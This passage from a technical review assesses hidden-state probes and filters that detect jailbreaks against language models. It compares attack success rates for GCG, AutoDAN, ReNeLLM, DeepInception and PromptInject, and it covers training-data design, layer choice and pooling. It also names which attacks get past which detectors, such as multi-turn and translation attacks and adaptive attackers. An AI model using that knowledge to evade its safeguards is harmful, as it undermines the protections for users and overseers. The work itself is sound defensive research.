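That saving depends on the filter using the hidden states of the model that will answer. Xu and colleagues tested Hidden State Guard, a similar defence based on the work of Zhou and colleagues, and found that it added 3.23 seconds and about 5.9 gigabytes of memory. Llama Guard added only 0.82 seconds but took 15.3 gigabytes. Xu and colleagues attribute Hidden State Guard's overhead to an extra pass through a 7-billion-parameter model, followed by the classifier. They ran this second model just to produce hidden states. Doing so makes it possible to protect a model whose internals are inaccessible, but the defence then uses about as many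 resources as a guard model and loses the main advantage of a plug-in.

### Results against six kinds of jailbreak

Qian and Sha tested the filter with about 100 prompts per attack. They used a guard model, Llama Guard 3, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe. They rejected the common shortcut of searching replies for refusal phrases because it produced too many false positives.

The table shows attack success rates for the filter and two other defences. Self-Reminder surrounds the user's request with instructions to answer responsibly. Self-Examination prompts the model itself to judge whether a text is harmful.

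| Model | Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | ReNeLLM | DeepInception | In-context | GPTFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | None | 38% | 10% | 20% | 44% | 0% | 30% |
| | Self-Examination | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| | Self-Reminder | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| | Filter | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Mistral | Self-Reminder | 6% | 92% | 59% | 19% | 0% | 80% |
| | Filter | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
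| Vicuna | None | 94% | 100% | 84% | 77% | 29% | 51% |
| | Filter | 10% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The filter's advantage is clearest on the weaker models. On Mistral, it cut the success rates of all six attacks from between 56% and 98% to 8% or less, while with Self-Reminder, AutoDAN still succeeded 92% of the time and GPTFuzz 80%. The optimised safety prompt from Zheng and colleagues did worse still, with attack success rates of 63% to 100%. The perplexity filter was slightly better than the hidden-state filter only on GCG, which succeeded 0% of the time against the former and 4% against the latter.

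On Llama 2 the gap almost disappears. Summed across the six columns, the attack success rates were 6 percentage points for Self-Reminder, 8 for Self-Examination, and 2 for the filter. With about 100 prompts per attack, these differences are only a few replies. Self-Reminder needs no training and no access to the model's internals, so the Llama 2 results give little reason to prefer a probe.

The filter also did well on plain harmful requests. On Mistral it reduced the success rate on AdvBench from 77% to 0%, but this comparison is the most likely to be affected by the overlap with UltraSafety. On Llama 2 the rate without a defense was already 0% for both AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

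### The choice of *k*

The Llama 2 results above use *k* = 7. Qian and Sha don't give a value of *k* for the main Mistral results, but the figures are identical to those for *k* = 3 in their separate test of *k*. In that test they trained a filter for each *k* from 1 to 8 and attacked it with all six methods. AutoDAN and the in-context attack stayed at 0% throughout, and GPTFuzz never exceeded 1%. ReNeLLM and DeepInception behaved very differently:

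| *k* | Llama 2: ReNeLLM | Llama 2: DeepInception | Llama 2: AUC | Mistral: ReNeLLM | Mistral: DeepInception | Mistral: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 0.9999 | 3% | 6% | 0.9990 |
| 2 | 21% | 50% | 0.9994 | 12% | 0% | 0.9986 |
| 3 | 23% | 12% | 0.9994 | 8% | 0% | 0.9998 |
| 4 | 21% | 3% | 0.9998 | 17% | 0% | 0.9991 |
| 5 | 21% | 58% | 0.9999 | 66% | 0% | 0.9990 |
| 6 | 29% | 60% | 0.9997 | 64% | 0% | 0.9992 |
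| 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.9999 | 62% | 0% | 0.9997 |
| 8 | 31% | 66% | 0.9997 | 66% | 0% | 0.9988 |

On Llama 2, ReNeLLM succeeded 21% to 31% of the time at every *k* except 7, where it never succeeded. DeepInception ranged from 0% to 66%. These differences are too large to come from chance in a sample of 100 prompts, although even 0 successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a true rate of a few per cent. The results also show no trend that would explain why seven tokens should work and six or eight should not.

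Missing information can't explain the jump between *k* = 7 and *k* = 8, because the filter with *k* = 8 has all the inputs of the filter with *k* = 7 plus 4,096 more. If its extra weights were zero and the rest matched the smaller filter's, it would give exactly the same scores. So weights that block both attacks exist at *k* = 8, but training produced different ones.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. These classifiers can behave very differently on other kinds of data. The researchers found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Changing only the random seed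 (the number that fixes a program's random choices) could be enough to cause it. They recommend testing the required behaviour directly, because ordinary held-out accuracy doesn't distinguish good classifiers from bad ones.

The AUC columns fit that description closely. Qian and Sha report an AUC of at least 0.9986 for every filter, including those that let through two-thirds of the attempts with one attack. The filters perform almost identically on plain requests, but nothing in Llama 2's training data, as described, determines how they should classify a request hidden inside a coding task or a story. Whether a given filter blocks such a request may depend on chance differences in training.

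If so, *k* may not be the cause of the swings. A filter trained at *k* = 7 with a different seed might let ReNeLLM through, and one at *k* = 8 might stop it. Qian and Sha report one success rate for each combination of *k* and attack, with no spread over repeated training runs. Training each size ten times would show whether *k* is the cause, and it would take little extra compute because the hidden states only have to be computed once.

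They explain part of the pattern differently, arguing that the filter defends better at *k* = 4 because the last four tokens are always the same. At *k* = 4 on Llama 2, DeepInception's success rate does drop to 3%, but ReNeLLM's stays at 21%, and on Mistral the filter does worse at *k* = 4 than at *k* = 3. The results better support their observation about GCG, whose success rate on Llama 2 falls from 21% at *k* = 1 to 8% at *k* = 2 and 1% at *k* = 3. All of those positions lie in the template, so the improvement doesn't come from reading the gibberish suffix directly.

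DeepInception succeeded 44% of the time on undefended Llama 2 but 48% to 66% of the time with five of the eight filters, even though a filter that can only block requests should never raise an attack's success rate. The gap between 44% and 66% is larger than chance would normally produce. Perhaps the attack prompts or replies differed between the two experiments, or perhaps the test of *k* counted every prompt that got past the filter, including those the model then refused. Qian and Sha give no explanation, so the exact rates are less reliable than the overall finding that they are unstable.

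The main results use *k* = 7 for one model and *k* = 3 for the other, in each case the value with the lowest total success rate across the six test attacks. If the researchers chose these values for that reason, the main results are too optimistic, because an operator can't tune a filter on attacks that haven't appeared yet. Their remark that the filter needs suitable tuning to hold up against advanced attacks is some evidence that they did.

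The values of *k* could instead have been chosen by AUC, without looking at any jailbreaks. On Mistral, *k* = 3 also has the highest AUC. On Llama 2, *k* = 7 ties with *k* = 1 and *k* = 5 for the highest AUC, so choosing 7 by AUC alone would have taken luck. Choosing either of the other two would have left DeepInception at 48% or 58%.

The average over the eight filters shows roughly what an operator could expect from choosing *k* at random. On Llama 2, ReNeLLM succeeds 21% of the time on average and DeepInception 37%, compared with 20% and 44% with no defence. A typical filter therefore gives little or no protection against these two families, though most or all of the filters work well against GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz. It would be sounder to choose *k* using some jailbreak families and report results on others.

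### Other models and attacks

Each filter works with only one model, even when two models have hidden states of the same length, as Llama 2 and Mistral do. Retraining takes little compute, but the operator has to check again that the new filter stops the attacks. This check is essential because results are unstable across *k*.

The three models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters each, so the results may not apply to later models. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models and found average success rates of 62% on the same version of Mistral, but 17% on OpenAI's o1-mini and 23% on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One attack, ReNeLLM, still succeeded 69% of the time on o1-mini and 80% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Hidden State Filter was least stable on ReNeLLM and one other attack.

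In the same study, Xu and colleagues tested Hidden State Guard against all 13 attacks on Mistral and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Compared with no defence, it cut the success rate of each of 11 attacks, including ReNeLLM, by at least 96% on both models. Hidden-state classifiers can therefore work well against ReNeLLM, even though Qian and Sha's filters had trouble with it.

Hidden State Guard had two clear weaknesses. Against ActorBreaker, which approaches its target over several conversation turns, it reduced the success rate by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama 3. About half of the attempts on Mistral still succeeded. Against MultiJail, which translates requests into other languages, the reductions were 20% and 49%. Qian and Sha's six attacks include no multi-turn or translation attacks.

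Xu and colleagues also found that the guard caused little or no loss of accuracy on harmless tasks. But the tasks were mostly maths and logic problems, with some questions about American football. These prompts look nothing like jailbreaks, so a filter that blocked every role-play or coding request with an unusual format could have passed the same test.

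## What training data does the classifier need?

The training set Qian and Sha describe for Llama 2 leaves out disguised requests. A more complete set consists of plain harmful requests, jailbroken versions of them, ordinary traffic, and hard negatives, which are harmless requests that look harmful.

### What each part teaches

The probe learns from plain harmful requests which content counts as harmful. If the only other examples are everyday prompts, it can separate the two groups by topic and flag anything that mentions malware. Adding hard negatives, which are harmless prompts on the same topics, prevents this. For example, a question about how antivirus software recognises malware has the same topic as a request to write malware, so the probe can't tell them apart by topic.

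The classifier needs examples of harmful requests disguised by many different jailbreaks, all labeled harmful. These work best when the training data also includes harmless requests in the same disguises, as WildGuard's does, so that the disguise does not predict the label. The classifier also needs ordinary traffic, which keeps false positives down on the requests users send most often. Almost all real requests are harmless, so even a low false positive rate on ordinary traffic affects many people.

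Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe such a dataset in detail in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. They used the training data to fit the probe's weights, the validation data to set the threshold and choose the best of 100 training runs, and the test data to measure the result.

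| Kind of data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless* | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long coding prompts | No | No | Yes |
| *Harmful* | | | |
| Short attack requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts | No | No | Yes |
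| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attack requests rewritten as narratives | No | No | Yes |

The training, validation and test sets differ on purpose, because a threshold tuned on data just like the test data would make the probe look better than it will be in use, where traffic keeps changing. The team took ordinary training prompts from one Google product and used traffic from another for validation and testing. The ordinary validation prompts exclude coding, while the ordinary test prompts are all about coding, which is closer to cybersecurity and so more likely to cause false positives.

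The training data has no very long prompts because training on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The long harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. The training data also leaves out known jailbreaks and narrative attacks, so the tests on those measure how well a probe detects kinds of attack it wasn't trained on.

Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short attacks and the short hard negatives. The hard negatives include questions about famous past breaches and requests to check code for weaknesses. The multi-turn conversations are synthetic. The harmful ones start innocently and escalate, while the harmless ones take a similar course but never become malicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the narrative attacks. Rewriting a request can remove the harm, so an automated rater checked that each attack still produced a harmful reply.

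The training set has only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. This breakdown has no entry for hard negatives, although the plan includes them. Another table lists validation examples for jailbreaks, although the plan reserves jailbreaks for testing. The plan is a good model, but these discrepancies leave some doubt about how closely the team followed it.

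### When the source predicts the label

The worst mistake in building a training set is to take every harmful example from one source and every harmless example from another. Anything that distinguishes the two sources then also predicts the label. Suppose source A is a list of harmful commands and source B is a collection of everyday questions:

| Request | Source | Form | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
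| Write a guide to forging passports | A | Command | Harmful |
| Write a script that steals passwords | A | Command | Harmful |
| Write a plan for robbing a bank | A | Command | Harmful |
| What is the capital of Peru? | B | Question | Harmless |
| How long should I boil an egg? | B | Question | Harmless |
| Why is the sky blue? | B | Question | Harmless |

Suppose also that a hidden state has just two entries. The first is +3 for a command and −3 for a question. The second is +1 for harmful content and −1 for harmless content. In all six requests, the first entry is three times the second. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its entry, so if both weights start at zero, the first stays three times the second. Say they reach 1.5 and 0.5, and the constant stays at zero. Every harmful request then scores 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, and every harmless one scores −5. The probe classifies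 all six correctly, as it would any others that follow the two sources' pattern.

Now a user asks, "How do I forge a passport?" The score is 1.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 1 = −4, which the logistic function turns into a probability of about 2%, so the probe lets the request through. "Write a poem about autumn" scores +4, and the probe blocks it. The second entry has the correct sign both times, but the first entry, with its larger weight, contributes more to the score. Adding equal numbers of harmful questions and harmless commands to the training data would solve the problem. The effects on the first weight would cancel out, and the probe would rely on the second entry alone.

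Public datasets are often arranged like sources A and B. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's benchmark, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. The datasets are also easy to tell apart, since a classifier using features derived from the hidden states identified a prompt's source with 96.6% accuracy. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), another study of probes for malicious prompts, uses 13 benchmarks, but only four contain both kinds of prompt. Its four sets of jailbreaks or harmful instructions contain no harmless prompts.

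The Hidden State Filter's training set has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues trained probes on similar combinations of data, and the probes' accuracy fell sharply on harmful prompts that had been rewritten to be harmless but keep the same form.

### Breaking the link between source and label

The most direct remedy is to train on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built a set of about a million such requests. They took harmful requests from public datasets and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrite each one as a real person might type it. Claude also wrote a harmless version that kept as many of the words as possible. For example, one harmful request asks which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and its harmless version asks the same about stage money. The two versions typically differ by about seven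 words. Wu and Wei also tracked words that kept appearing only in the harmful requests or only in the harmless ones, and had later pairs use them on the other side so that no single word would reveal the label.

For their jailbreak dataset, they put both twins in the same disguise, using 257 public jailbreak templates and four encodings, such as simple ciphers. Both versions end with the same refusal from the assistant. The template, format and reply therefore give no clue to the label. Each prompt is labeled by its side of the pair, so a supposedly harmless twin that still asks for something harmful gets the wrong label unless a later check catches it.

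Matched pairs can't replace ordinary traffic, because their harmless prompts all resemble harmful ones. Another remedy is to use sources that contain both classes, but this helps less, because harmful and harmless prompts in one dataset may still come from different writers or follow different templates. Fomin found that accuracy dropped substantially on unseen datasets, even those containing both classes. Statistical corrections, such as reweighting the examples or removing directions that identify the dataset, did not eliminate this drop, so changing the data is probably more effective than correcting for it afterwards.

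Near-duplicates between the training and test data also make a test too easy. Kramár and colleagues made their long attack prompts by inserting short harmful requests into large amounts of code. They found that 1,711 of the 2,147 prompts (about 80%) contained a request that was already in their training data, and they removed these, leaving 436. Splitting the data by request, so that every version of a request stays in the same set, avoids this problem. Wu and Wei similarly keep both halves of each pair together.

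Developers can find hard negatives in public collections such as XSTest, a test for over-refusal. It includes harmless questions with dangerous-sounding words, such as how to kill a Python process, and unsafe prompts for contrast. A team that trains on XSTest needs a different set to measure false positives. General collections also rarely cover a specialised field in depth. Kramár's team needed cybersecurity experts because the hardest cases in that field depend on technical details.

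### Synthetic data from a written list

Collecting enough matched examples by hand is slow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes generating them from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, called a constitution. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of school chemistry or common medicines. It also classes phishing scams as "harmless", because this classifier should flag only chemical weapons.

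A language model trained to help with any request, including harmful ones, writes prompts for every category on both lists. The team filters out refusals, then varies the prompts using translation, paraphrasing and known jailbreak techniques, sometimes in combination. If the policy changes, the team can edit the categories and generate new data. Because the same model writes both the harmful and harmless prompts, writing style is a weaker clue to the label. Style may still be a clue, though, because the team also adds harmless prompts from contractors but no harmful ones.

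Including data generated from the harmless list improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by more than 40%, even though the version without it still trained on the contractors' prompts. The likely reason is that a classifier trained without this data gives higher scores to innocent chemistry questions. The operator then has to raise the threshold to let those questions through, which lets more attacks through as well. Sharma and colleagues also removed each of three groups of harmless categories in turn (ordinary chemistry, harms unrelated to chemistry, and everyday tasks), and leaving out any group made the classifiers worse.

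These classifiers are fine-tuned language models, so the results may not fully apply to probes. The same data can also train probes, however. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts from an early version of the dataset. Half of the prompts were requests for information about making biological weapons.

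### Hard and soft labels

Training labels can be hard (0 or 1) or soft (a probability, usually from a larger classifier). The same loss function works for both. With a soft label of 0.8, the loss is lowest when the probe also outputs 0.8, so the probe can learn that some cases are less clear-cut than others.

This extra information made little difference in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), where Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4. They used soft labels from a fine-tuned version of the same model, but found that hard labels from the synthetic data pipeline gave similar performance. A team with a good written list therefore has little reason to build a large classifier just to produce soft labels. Such a classifier could still help label real conversations, which don't come with labels.

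### How many examples are enough?

The same team trained its probes on about a quarter of the available data because using more did not improve them. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger training sets made their classifiers substantially more robust. The results probably differ because a linear probe has far fewer weights to fit than a fine-tuned language model, so it stops improving sooner. Others cannot use a quarter of one company's dataset as a target for their own data collection.

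Wu and Wei give more general figures. They trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and 1 million labelled examples, and measured error as 1 minus the AUC. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. As the number of labels *D* grows, the error *E* falls towards a floor *F*, which is lower for larger models. For probes that use every layer and token, the following equation fits the results fairly well:

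*E* = *F* + (0.5 − *F*) × *D*₀ / (*D*₀ + *D*)

Here *D*₀ is the number of labels needed to bring the error halfway from guessing to the floor. When the probe had to tell true statements from false ones, *D*₀ was 8,200 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 240 for one with 72 billion. Going 90% of the way takes nine times as many labels, or about 74,000 for the small model and 2,200 for the large one. A simpler probe on the last token needed fewer labels to approach its own floor. The equation also fits the jailbreak data, but with a different constant, so these numbers are only a rough guide to jailbreak detection.

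On some public safety datasets, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model came close to its best AUC with 32 labels. But Wu and Wei found that a classifier that only counts words could also predict the labels in the public datasets where probes did so well. When a few dozen examples are enough, it may be because the dataset is easy rather than because the probe is especially good.

### Does it help to add jailbreaks?

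Adding jailbreaks to the training data usually improves detection of the kinds added, as it did for Qian and Sha's Vicuna filter. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports a large rise in detection after adding only five multi-turn jailbreaks. Its detectors use hidden states from models that process both images and text. The added examples came from the same dataset as the test examples, so the result shows that a detector can learn a known family of jailbreaks from a few examples, but it doesn't show whether the detector would catch a new family.

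A small number of examples is not always enough. The Gemini training set includes 41 multi-turn attacks, yet the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 26% of multi-turn attacks in testing. Their task was probably harder, since the probe also had to avoid flagging harmless conversations designed to resemble the attacks.

Varied training data seems to help more broadly. Sharma and colleagues found that using more kinds of transformation generally made their classifiers more robust. Adding attacks written by a language model improved their first system, but they left such data out of a later one because the harmless examples from the same process were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels noisy. Poor attacks can also make a classifier worse, so they recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful reply from a model without safety training.

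### Specification for a sound training set

- A written list defines forbidden and allowed content, including allowed topics that are close to the forbidden ones.
- Each harmful request has a harmless twin of similar length and form, from the same writer or model.
- Every jailbreak template, language and encoding appears with both harmful and harmless requests.
- Ordinary prompts come from the product's own traffic where possible, and some harmful requests imitate their style.
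- Experts label the borderline cases and discard those they can't agree on.
- All versions of a request stay in the same split. Some jailbreak families and at least one source of ordinary prompts appear only in the test set.
- The first version has a few thousand examples, and the team adds more until the error on unfamiliar validation data stops falling.
- A simple word-counting classifier serves as a check. If it does almost as well as the probe, the wording gives away too many of the labels.

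## Which layers, tokens and types of classifier work best?

The choice of tokens has made the largest measured difference to a probe's performance, especially in long prompts. The choice of layers matters less, provided the probe doesn't rely on an early one alone. How much a more complex classifier helps varies from model to model.

### Layers

Researchers often use a layer near the middle of the model, as Kramár and colleagues did for Gemini. Other teams choose the layer by experiment. For one of its detectors, *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) scores 125 harmful and 125 harmless prompts at each layer and picks the layer where the two groups are furthest apart relative to their spread. It searches only the second half of the model because early layers mostly reflect the surface of the text.

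*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares probes at layers 8 and 16 and shows the risk of using an early layer. The layer-16 probe separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.933, against 0.643 at layer 8. The layer-8 probe was better at telling two collections of harmless text apart (AUC 0.866), so it had mostly learned to recognise topics. At the thresholds used, the layer-16 probe flagged 89% of plain harmful prompts and the layer-8 probe 21%. The accurate early-layer classifiers of Zhou and colleagues may have had the same weakness.

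A probe can also combine several layers. Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, a paper for the USENIX Security 2026 conference, built such a detector and called it Sentinel. Their method has four steps:

1. For every layer, train a small neural network to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the last token's hidden state. Discard layers with a low AUC.
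2. Disguise harmful prompts in 16 ways, for example as fiction or role-play, and record how each layer's probe scores each disguise.
3. Go through the remaining layers from the highest AUC to the lowest. Keep a layer only if its pattern of scores differs enough from those of the layers already kept.
4. Join the hidden states from the chosen layers into one long vector and train a final classifier on it.

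The procedure includes step 3 because neighbouring layers contain nearly the same information. It selected five to eight layers per model, spread over much of the model's depth. For the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, these were layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20, and for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, they ranged from layer 1 to layer 32. No single layer was enough to detect every disguise, but disguises missed at one layer were often detectable at another.

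That is a good argument for combining layers, but the test results support it only weakly. Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 descriptions of explicit images and 1,000 sentences about pleasant scenes at home. Three of their test sets are also prompts for image generators. Sentinel's accuracy on these was 88% to 99.5% across six models, but describing an explicit image is very different from asking a chatbot for dangerous instructions.

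A fourth test set, Labelled, mixes tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text. Sentinel scored about 84% on it with every model, but a detector that flagged every prompt would do equally well, because about 84% of the prompts are harmful. The precision and recall in the paper imply that Sentinel flagged at least 90% of the harmless prompts. With the false positive rate held to 1%, it caught only 5% to 26% of the harmful ones.

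Sentinel reached 91% accuracy on a benchmark that Liu and colleagues describe as 5,000 jailbreak prompts, while three other detectors that use a model's internals reached 67% to 72%. If the benchmark contains no harmless prompts, accuracy is the same as recall, and a detector could score higher by flagging too much. Sentinel also scored 97% on a mixture of harmful and harmless conversations. This is better evidence, although the harmful conversations came from different datasets than the harmless ones.

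Using several layers helped most clearly against attackers who knew the detector's weights and threshold. These attackers got past a single-layer version of Sentinel every time, but got past the full version at most 58% of the time. The exact choice of layers mattered little. Replacing the chosen group with a slightly worse one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.3%.

A probe can also use the output of a layer's attention or feed-forward step instead of the hidden state. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes consistently worked better with either output than with the hidden state. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), which tests probes in 20 areas of compliance, switching to these outputs changed the average AUC by at most 0.004. The option is worth trying, but it does not reliably help.

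### Linear and non-linear classifiers

A linear probe divides hidden states with a flat boundary. If harmful requests form several separate clusters, a curved boundary may fit them better. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, AAAI 2026) combines both kinds of boundary in one detector.

Its linear part uses the refusal direction, the difference of means that Arditi and colleagues introduced. For each layer, AlignTree measures how far the last token's hidden state *h* points along this direction *r*:

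projection = (*h* · *r*) / |*r*|

The non-linear part uses support vector machines (SVMs) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. These compare a new hidden state with stored training examples and give nearby examples more influence, so the decision boundary can be curved. Goren and colleagues train one SVM for every layer at each of eight token positions (the prompt's first three and last five). For a model with N layers, they keep the N/2 most accurate SVMs and convert each one's output to a probability.

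For a model with 32 layers, this means training 256 support vector machines and keeping 16. Their outputs and the 32 projections give 48 numbers for each prompt. A random forest then averages the outputs of 50 decision trees, each of which applies at most six yes-or-no tests to these numbers. The system blocks the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold that the team chose to favour precision, the share of flags that are correct.

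Goren and colleagues trained the first stage on plain harmful requests from five public lists and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They trained the forest on different prompts, including jailbreaks from PAIR and AutoDAN, and on harmless prompts from Alpaca and XSTest. They tested nine models from three families. The table gives attack success rates for one model from each family on two attacks that were not in the training data. MalwareGen consists of requests for malicious code, and PromptInject consists of instructions to ignore the model's earlier instructions.

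| Model | Attack | No defence | Refusal direction only | RBF machines only | AlignTree with linear machines | Full AlignTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | MalwareGen | 91% | 89% | 33% | 61% | 4% |
| | PromptInject | 50% | 52% | 46% | 43% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MalwareGen | 9% | 5% | 2% | 7% | 5% |
| | PromptInject | 43% | 44% | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | MalwareGen | 24% | 21% | 26% | 8% | 10% |
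| | PromptInject | 50% | 54% | 37% | 29% | 40% |

The refusal direction alone gave almost no protection on the small Qwen model or against PromptInject. Adding curved boundaries greatly changed Qwen's results on MalwareGen but barely changed Llama's. On Gemma, the version with linear machines did better against both attacks. Goren and colleagues suggest that some versions did well on one model and badly on another because the models' developers used different refusal training.

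AlignTree also cut PAIR's success rate from 51% to 6% on Qwen and from 36% to 10% on Gemma, though the forest had been trained on other PAIR prompts. It did not increase refusals on four sets of harmless questions, but those sets test science knowledge and common sense, so they contain few prompts that a detector would mistake for an attack.

Results from another task suggest that a small neural network often adds little over a linear probe. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trained both types to detect false statements by models, and their AUCs differed by no more than 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Nonlinear classifiers may help more with jailbreak detection, because disguised requests form a more varied group, but only one of the three AlignTree models above shows a large gain.

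### Evidence before the last token

The last token's hidden state may not retain everything a probe needs. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, May 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo3 7B, using probes trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. The probes were tested on harmful requests from the SorryBench benchmark, first in plain form and then inside jailbreak templates, which gave 900 jailbreaks per model.

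The probes flagged about 95% of the plain requests on every model, but their recall on jailbreaks was only 87% on Mistral, 72% on Llama and 64% on OLMo3. The probes first reduce each hidden state to 64 numbers. Enlarging them by raising this to 1,024 increased Llama's recall to 78% but lowered OLMo3's to 56%.

Doda then applied the same probes to every token in the jailbreaks that the probes had missed. Software could locate the original harmful request in 87 of Llama's 250 misses, 65 of Mistral's 118 and 127 of OLMo3's 328. In all of these prompts, the score passed the threshold somewhere within the request but was below it at the last token. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.174.

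The probe also passes the threshold at some token in every harmless XSTest prompt. On Llama, the highest score in those prompts averaged 0.998 too. The high scores within harmful requests are therefore weak evidence of harm, and they don't show that the probe detects the harm when the model reads the request and loses it later. A detector that used the highest score would have flagged all the jailbreaks and all the harmless prompts.

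One reason may be that Doda's probes trained only on last tokens, so nothing in training kept their scores low on other tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found the same problem on tasks unrelated to jailbreaks. When it applied a direction fitted at the last token to every token and took the maximum score, AUC fell in all six cases, by up to 0.10. Taking the maximum can work when the classifier is trained that way. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), features trained with a maximum beat features trained with an average in all 12 tests of hallucination detection.

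Doda's alternative is to model the whole sequence of hidden states. PCA first reduces each one to 64 numbers. Doda then fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as a series of moves between a few unobserved states, here two, each of which tends to produce its own range of values. For a new prompt with *T* tokens from the user and reduced hidden states *z*, the score is:

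*s* = (1/*T*) × [log *p*(*z* | harmful) − log *p*(*z* | harmless)]

A positive score means that the harmful model fits the sequence better. Dividing by *T* stops long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they have more tokens. Doda chose the threshold using the plain training prompts, without any jailbreaks. The sequence model recovered most of the misses and also produced fewer false positives:

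| Model | Jailbreaks flagged: last token | Jailbreaks flagged: sequence | Misses recovered | XSTest flagged: last token | XSTest flagged: sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3 7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 36.0% | 6.0% |

These are large improvements on both measures, so a different threshold for the last-token probe could not explain them. But the test doesn't include harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates, so the sequence model may partly be responding to long, unusual prompts, which happen to fit its harmful model better than its harmless one. Prompt length alone doesn't fully explain the result, since it correlated only weakly to moderately with the score within each dataset. Doda presents the method as a way to diagnose failures, not as a finished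 detector.

Averaging the hidden states over all tokens is a simpler way to use the whole prompt, but results differ widely. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports an average AUC of 0.952 using the last token, 0.885 using the maximum over all tokens and 0.853 using their average. Liu and colleagues also found averaging much worse, with an accuracy of 33% on one test. A badly placed threshold may be part of the reason, since 33% is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

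In the state-space model Mamba, by contrast, the average hidden state worked better than the last token's. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), a linear probe had an AUC of 0.998 on the average and 0.718 on the last token. Mamba has no direct access to earlier tokens and carries information about them in a fixed-size memory, which may be why its last position retains less. The test had only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

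### Turning many token scores into one

If a probe scores every token, it needs a rule for combining the scores, known as pooling. Kramár and colleagues compared several such rules. Let *xⱼ* be the hidden state at token *j* of a prompt with *n* tokens. A mean linear probe averages the token scores:

*s* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *xⱼ*

A moving-average probe uses the same trained weights but keeps a running score that gives recent tokens more influence:

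*eⱼ* = *α*(*w* · *xⱼ*) + (1 − *α*)*eⱼ₋₁*, starting from *e*₀ = 0

*s* = maxⱼ *eⱼ*

The team set *α* to 0.5, so each new token counts for half of the running score. The maximum of this score then corresponds to the most suspicious point in the prompt.

The other probes first pass each hidden state through a small neural network with two layers of width 100, which gives a shorter vector *yⱼ*. An attention probe learns which tokens deserve the most weight. Each of its *heads*, numbered *h*, has a vector *qₕ* that sets the weights and a vector *vₕ* that scores the tokens:

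*s* = Σₕ [Σⱼ exp(*qₕ* · *yⱼ*)(*vₕ* · *yⱼ*)] / [Σⱼ exp(*qₕ* · *yⱼ*)]

For each head, the fraction is a weighted average. The software can update it one token at a time by keeping running totals of the top and bottom, so the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the prompt. MultiMax drops the weights and takes each head's highest token score:

*s* = Σₕ maxⱼ (*vₕ* · *yⱼ*)

A rolling-window probe is a compromise between the two. It calculates an attention-weighted average within each run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. For one head and a window that ends at token *t*:

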